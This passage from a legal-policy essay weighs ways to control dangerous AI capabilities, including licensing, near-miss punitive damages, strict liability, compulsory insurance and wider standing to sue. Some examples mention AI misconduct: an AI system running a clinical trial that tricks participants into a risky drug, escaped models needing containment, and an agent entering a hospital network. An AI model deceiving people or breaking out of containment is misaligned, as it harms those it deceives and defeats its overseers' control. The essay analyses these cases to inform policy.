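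There is a serious argument for requiring a court's approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. A hostile administration could therefore shut down a competitor's model, or a critic's, for up to 45 days on weak evidence. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting as a supply-chain risk. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had come to worry more about the government enforcing rules against it than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

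A spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim criticises most of the draft but thinks its rules for company security, escaped models and automated AI research improve on those in the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

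Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary act at once but requiring a judge to approve the order within a few days. That would protect the public during the first week while giving the company prompt judicial review.

Industry complained about an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft of the FRONTIER Act, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports, while a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models because of the Hugging Face incident, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raises a more practical problem, since rules achieve little without staff to apply them.

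The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods allowed a developer to build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the department could not apply the law to that model unless Congress acted.

### Whether to require a licence first

None of these laws requires a developer to get the government's permission before releasing a general-purpose model, as a licensing law would. American drug companies, for example, must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it.

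The case for licensing is strongest when a release is hard to reverse, as when a developer publishes a model's weights. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the model best, so the regulator does not have to find and prove a danger in a few days.

The weakness of this approach is the tests. Unlike a drug trial, which can measure whether patients recover, an AI evaluation usually measures performance on a proxy task. Suppose 1 in 100 new models is dangerous, and the regulator's test fails 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, it would fail 90 dangerous ones and 990 safe ones, or 11 safe models for every dangerous one. Ignoring the cost of running the system, licensing would make sense only if releasing a dangerous model did more than 11 times as much damage as holding back a safe one.

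The risk of a catastrophe could easily justify a licence requirement that delays safe models, and further tests might clear many of them. But if the dangerous models would cause only moderate harm, or if criminals could get similar ones from abroad, the delays might do more harm than they prevented. Large companies can afford a long review more easily than small ones, and officials could use licences to favour their allies. If courts treated publishing a model's weights as speech, requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint, which American law rarely allows.

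The FRONTIER Act licenses the verifiers instead. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that this draws on specialists' expertise and leaves the government to intervene only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. This approach is a reasonable compromise while testing methods are still changing, because a verifier can adopt a better test more quickly than Congress can amend a statute. But the companies would choose and pay their verifiers, who might compete by being lenient. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to be independent and letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be too dangerous. It also gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, so a victim could sue one only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

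Licensing would be easiest to defend for a narrow group of releases, such as publishing the weights of a model that has already shown a serious ability to help make biological weapons. The regulator would have evidence of the danger, and a release approved by mistake could not be undone.

### Britain's ban on tools for making abuse images

Some tools have so little lawful use that a legislature can ban them outright. In February 2025 the British government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to create sexual images of children. The maximum sentence was five years in prison, and prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone had used the tool to make an image.

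The offence covers things "made or adapted" for that purpose, so it is narrower than a pure capability test, under which an ordinary image generator could be illegal because a determined user might misuse it. The FTC's order against Rytr drew a similar line, but the British one is easier to defend because a tool adapted to make abuse images has no legitimate use comparable to an honest customer drafting a review.

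Developers need to test whether ordinary image generators can produce child abuse images. Creating such an image is already a crime, so a developer whose test produced one risked prosecution. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run these tests under strict conditions. Authorised testers could then look for the ability before release and help the developer remove it, instead of waiting for abuse images to appear online.

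## Proposals to change liability and widen access to court

Existing laws rely mainly on officials to address dangerous capabilities. Reformers have also proposed giving private people more power, either by making developers pay for risks they now ignore or by letting more plaintiffs into court. Four questions help compare these proposals. Could a federal court hear the case under Article III? Which latent capabilities would the proposal cover: those that are known, missed by testers, blocked by safeguards, or reachable with further work? Would it apply before anyone is hurt? How many false alarms would it cause, meaning suits or payments over capabilities that would never have hurt anyone?

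### Charging for the disaster that nearly happened

A developer that causes a large enough catastrophe will never pay for it in full, because the damages would bankrupt it or no working court would be left to award them. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting money earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller injury in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. The court would add punitive damages on top of the victim's compensation to reflect the larger risk.

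In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks 100 people into taking a risky drug, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

The same method would work for Model M. Suppose criminals use it to shut down the hospital's emergency department, at a cost of $5 million. A jury finds that releasing the model with its existing safeguards carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack on hospitals and power companies across the country, with a loss of $500 billion:

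$500 billion × 1/10,000 = $50 million

The developer would pay $55 million in all. But it pays only if a near miss actually happens and somebody wins a lawsuit over it. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *L* the loss and *q* the probability of such a judgment, the award has to be larger for the developer to feel the whole risk in advance:

punitive damages = p × L / q

The award should be $500 million if *q* is 10% and $50 billion if *q* is 0.1%, and many developers could not pay the larger sum. The rarer near misses are, the more likely the award is to exceed what a developer can pay, which is the problem this method was supposed to solve. Weil accepts that the method works badly if near misses are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect that. He suggests compulsory insurance partly to cover this case.

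American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a couple had won $145 million in punitive damages from their car insurer. As Sharkey (2003) recounts, the Supreme Court found this excessive under the Due Process Clause because the couple had already received $1 million in full compensation. The Court added that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation.

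Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), however, the Court said that the potential harm in such cases meant potential harm *to the plaintiff*, and that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all the victims of a national cyberattack would not be parties to the hospital's lawsuit. That may be a worse problem than the ratio, and no state legislature can remove it. A legislature could instead create a civil penalty payable to the state, but the constitutional ban on excessive fines would apply.

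State law usually also requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which would rule them out in most AI accidents. State courts and legislatures can change that rule. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal, Weil writes that legislatures are more likely to do so, because judges would have to change the rule for every kind of case, not only AI cases.

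The jury would also have to estimate a tiny probability. Weil answers that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen the system fail. That is true, but a jury has to turn a rough estimate into a sum of money, while a regulator can respond to one with a moderate precaution. If one expert puts the chance of the national attack at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the basic award is $500 million by the first estimate and $5 million by the second.

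A developer might also work hard to prevent small, embarrassing incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. In a discussion below the same summary, Weil responds by making the award depend on whether the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large one. If closer monitoring of accounts would have stopped both attacks, Model M's developer would owe the full amount. If the hospital attack exploited a quirk that could never matter elsewhere, the developer would owe little or nothing extra.

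Article III is not an obstacle here because the hospital has suffered a real injury, and the unrealised risk affects only how much the developer must pay. The method can apply to any kind of capability, but only after someone has used it. Until then, the method influences developers only through their expectation that they may have to pay.

### Strict liability

Weil would also apply *strict liability*, under which a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The hospital would then not have to show which reasonable precaution the developer had neglected.

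The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. To count as a frontier model, a model must be capable of causing a catastrophe, and its developer must have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run. But private people could sue only after suffering catastrophic harm, which includes at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The attorney general could seek an injunction, though the bill is unclear on whether harm must come first.

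The bill would count deaths, injuries and property damage cumulatively over twelve months, so it would cover a series of smaller attacks, unlike California's SB 53. It also covers capabilities that others unlock, because a developer that publishes its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any model derived from them within five years. This gives developers a strong reason to test what a model could do after fine-tuning.

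Under this threshold, nearly identical disasters could lead to different liability. If 99 people died, their families would have to prove negligence or rely on some other existing law, while one more death could make the developer strictly liable to everyone.

Some legislators have considered limiting liability instead. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois proposal, SB 3444, that would protect developers from suits over catastrophic harm if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Such a law would encourage disclosure but also remove ordinary negligence claims where the damage was greatest.

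### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. A developer with $100 billion that risks a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion loss faces an expected cost of only $200 million, although the expected harm is $2 billion. Weil therefore suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an insurer for its model nor raise enough money to insure itself could not deploy it. Under this requirement, Model M's test record would increase its developer's costs before any hospital was attacked.

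Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor operator must buy private insurance, currently about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a second layer, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what else to do for the victims.

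People living near two planned nuclear plants challenged that cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). The Supreme Court upheld the cap but held that the residents had standing because the plants would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation in normal operation, and probably would not have been built without the cap. The residents did not have to show that an accident was likely. A person who fears an AI catastrophe could argue for standing in the same way if the model or its data centre also causes an ordinary injury and the law under challenge makes that injury possible.

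Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe the way engineers can make a reactor safe. A liability cap makes sense mainly when the goal is to compensate victims, and it does little to encourage caution about losses above the cap.

But insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. Carrier Management (2026) describes three standard exclusions that insurers increasingly want to use, one of which removes cover for bodily injury and property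 damage linked to generative AI.

These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but the few companies that develop frontier models also have trouble getting enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS, and specialist AI policies stop at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Platkin LLP's complaint for the four nonprofits cites Anthropic's warning about the limits of the whole insurance industry from the November 10 version of the company's share-offering statement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) had already reported the warning from the original October filing, which mentioned a possible lack of expertise as well as capacity. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company also said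 its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

A catastrophic loss can be hard to insure even when its average yearly cost is modest. A 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of a $500 billion loss would justify a premium of about $50 million a year before expenses, which a large developer could afford. But the insurer would need access to $500 billion in the year of the disaster, and it could not spread the risk over thousands of unrelated customers, as it does with house fires. A legal requirement to insure the full loss could therefore amount to a ban, regardless of how dangerous the model actually was. Developers might be able to meet a requirement for $5 billion of cover, but the other $495 billion would remain uninsured. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a government backstop like Price-Anderson's for losses that private insurers cannot absorb.

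Even an insurer with enough money might not make AI safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, cite cyber insurance as evidence. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important details and set premiums mostly by a customer's revenue or industry, so companies gained little by improving their security. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Lawyers hired through the insurers sometimes made sure the causes of an incident were not written down, in case of litigation. Schwarcz and Wolff would start with mandatory reporting, which would give insurers and governments the data they lack.

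AI insurers have one advantage over those early cyber insurers, because capability tests can show what a frontier model can do before it causes a claim. The tests cannot show how often criminals will use it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably will not work without liability, since a company has little reason to insure against damages it will never owe. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability can hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their own insurance costs by more than the added safety is worth.

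### Suing for information

Congress can give people a right to information and let them sue when they do not get it. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted a pro-Israel lobbying group to disclose its donors and spending, but the Federal Election Commission had decided that the disclosure law did not cover the group. The Supreme Court held that the voters had standing because they lacked information that would help them judge candidates, even though millions of other voters lacked it too.

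A federal law could similarly require developers to publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. If Model M's developer withheld them, the hospital could claim standing without showing that an attack was likely. Under *TransUnion*, however, a plaintiff who objects only to how a company presented information, and suffers no consequence from it, has no standing. The hospital would therefore need to explain how it would use the results, such as to decide which systems to disconnect from the internet.

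A court would order disclosure in such a case and leave the model on the market, so a mistaken suit would do limited damage. The right would mainly help with known capabilities, including blocked ones. It would help with capabilities that developers had missed only if the law also required developers to look for them. Publishing too much detail could also help criminals.

### Suing for the government

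The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep part of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. Lawyers call this a *qui tam* suit. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), a former employee accused a state agency of overstating its staff's hours to get federal grants. He had lost nothing himself, but the Supreme Court held that he met Article III's requirements because Congress had in effect assigned him part of the government's claim. The suit still failed because the Act did not let private people sue a state.

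The Act could already apply to a developer that sold Model M to a federal agency and lied about its tests. Congress could go further by fining developers that conceal a dangerous capability and letting whistleblowers sue for a share of the fine. If the fine were $10 million and the share 25%, an engineer who exposed a hidden test result could earn $2.5 million. Whistleblowers could sue before any attack happened, and insiders are the people most likely to know about a capability that outsiders have missed.

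Such suits face a different constitutional objection under Article II, which gives executive power to the president. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held in *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* that a whistleblower who sues for the government exercises that power without a proper appointment. Justice Thomas had raised similar doubts the year before. The case went on appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, and appeals courts in several other circuits have upheld *qui tam* suits. Congress would take a risk by making these suits the main way to enforce an AI law. Rewards would also attract weak claims, though the government can ask a judge to dismiss them.

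### Standing by expected value

Sand's proposal to multiply the probability of harm by its size would change standing itself. The earlier estimate gave one hospital a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,100 from Model M. If an attack would cost it $20 million, its expected loss is:

0.0009 × $20 million = $18,000 a year

Courts hear disputes over much less than $18,000, so on this view the hospital could sue.

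The rule would also let nearly everyone sue. If an expert says that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing every American this year, and regulators value preventing one death at $10 million, each person's expected loss is $10, so all 340 million would qualify. A higher minimum, such as $1,000, would exclude them, but only until a plaintiff found an expert with a larger estimate. A judge could reduce this problem by using the lowest estimate that the evidence supports. Two of the hospital's three probabilities were guesses, so the lowest supported estimate of its expected loss might be close to zero.

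This reform could reach every type of capability and act before harm occurs, more directly than any other proposal. But it would require the Supreme Court to change its position, except in state courts whose own law allowed it.

### The cost of keeping watch

Some courts let people exposed to a dangerous substance recover the cost of medical tests before they fall ill. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), Michael Buckley had been covered in asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years while working in steam tunnels under New York. Although he had no symptoms, he sought a lump sum for future check-ups under the federal law on railway injuries. The Supreme Court refused, worried that tens of millions of people might have similar claims, which would leave less money for those who were ill. It left open a narrower remedy, such as a fund that pays for tests as they become necessary. State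 courts disagree on such claims, with Michigan refusing one over dioxin in 2005 and Massachusetts allowing smokers to seek the cost of lung scans in 2009.

The closest AI equivalent would be a hospital whose network an agent had entered without doing visible damage. The hospital would need to check for hidden changes and might have to watch its systems for months. Like Buckley, it could point to a specific event, and the intrusion may itself be an injury under Article III.

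A hospital that has only learned of Model M's test results has had no such contact. In federal court, its spending on monitoring would resemble the spending that the Supreme Court refused to count as an injury in *Clapper*. If courts did allow the claim, the developer could owe $1 billion to 5,000 hospitals that had each spent $200,000, even if no criminal ever obtained the model.

### State rights to sue and class actions

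State legislatures can avoid Article III by giving individuals the right to enforce a statute, called a *private right of action*, in state court. They can also base that right on what an AI system is capable of. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* describes a Michigan bill that would let minors and their guardians seek damages over companion chatbots that are "capable of" encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating.

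This is the most practical way for private plaintiffs to act on a capability before it causes harm, but the Michigan wording shows how easily such a rule could cover too much. Almost any general chatbot could encourage self-harm after enough hostile prompting. A better rule might cover only chatbots that do so in more than 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations with minors.

Class actions let many people with similar claims sue together. They suit harms from AI because one model may affect millions of people in the same way, each of whom has lost too little to sue alone. If a million customers lose $30 each, nobody will pay a lawyer to recover $30, but the class can claim $30 million. A class is harder to form when the model treats every user differently, because each claim then needs its own evidence. Legislators can make forming a class easier by placing liability on the developer, whose decisions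 are common to all the claims.

Every member of a class action must have standing to receive damages in federal court, so combining many people's risks in one suit does not create an injury. A class action can help when people have been harmed but nobody knows which of them the defendant harmed. In the earlier comparison with a rival's model, 90 attacks using Model M succeeded, but only 20 of them, or 22%, were due to Model M, so none of the 90 hospitals can prove that the model probably caused its loss. If each hospital lost $5 million, a court could make the developer pay 22% of every loss, or $100 million in total, which equals the losses from the 20 attacks due to the model. California's highest court took a similar approach in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which company had made it, so the court let them recover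 from the manufacturers according to market share.

### The case against suits without injury

Wider access to court can encourage weak claims. Goldberg and Hansen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, argue that private lawyers should seek remedies for injured people and leave the rest of enforcement to the state. An official can give a company time to fix an honest mistake, but a lawyer who earns a share of the penalties has a reason to look for technical violations that affect many people. Defendants may settle even weak claims because a trial is expensive and the possible penalty is enormous. One woman filed more than 600 suits in five years over information missing from the websites of hotels where she did not intend to stay. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under the federal telephone law in 2024, 67% more than the year before.

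Those numbers do not show how many of the suits were baseless, and the increase may be partly due to more illegal calls. *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), one of Goldberg and Hansen's main precedents, was about a website that published false details about a man. The Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider whether the errors had caused a concrete injury, and in 2017 that court found that they had. Goldberg and Hansen overstate the ruling when they write that the Supreme Court held the case should be dismissed.

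The concern about incentives is still valid. If a statute set damages of $5,000 per person for a missing line in a safety report, a developer with a million affected users could face a $5 billion claim over something that endangered nobody. Small firms would be the most likely to settle. But leaving all enforcement to attorneys general works only if they have the time, expertise and political will to act. Legislators could limit private plaintiffs to court orders and modest legal fees until someone is hurt, and give the developer a month to correct the problem before a suit begins. Under that rule, lawyers would earn little from trivial breaches, but a hospital could still ask a state judge to make a developer restore a missing safeguard.

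| Proposal | Survives Article III? | Latent capabilities reached | Acts before harm? | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss punitive damages | Yes, if the plaintiff is injured | All, once one causes a smaller harm | Before the catastrophe only | Awards based on unreliable probabilities |
| Strict liability | Yes, after harm | All, including some unlocked by others | Only by deterrence | Few suits, but may discourage safe models |
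| Compulsory insurance | Not needed for a state mandate | Mainly known ones | Yes | Safe models that nobody will insure |
| Right to information | Yes, if the plaintiff would use it | Known and blocked; missed ones if testing is required | Yes | Disputes over paperwork |
| *Qui tam* suits | Yes, but Article II is disputed | Mainly those insiders know about | Yes | Weak claims for rewards |
| Expected-value standing | Not under current law | All, if someone can estimate the risk | Yes | Very many |
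| Monitoring costs | Perhaps, after a specific intrusion | Those already used against the plaintiff | Before further harm | Large bills if mere fear is enough |
| State right to sue | Not needed in state court | Whatever the statute covers | Yes, if the statute allows it | Many, unless damages are limited |
| Class actions | Only for injured members, if they want damages | Those that have caused harm | Rarely | Costly settlements of weak claims |
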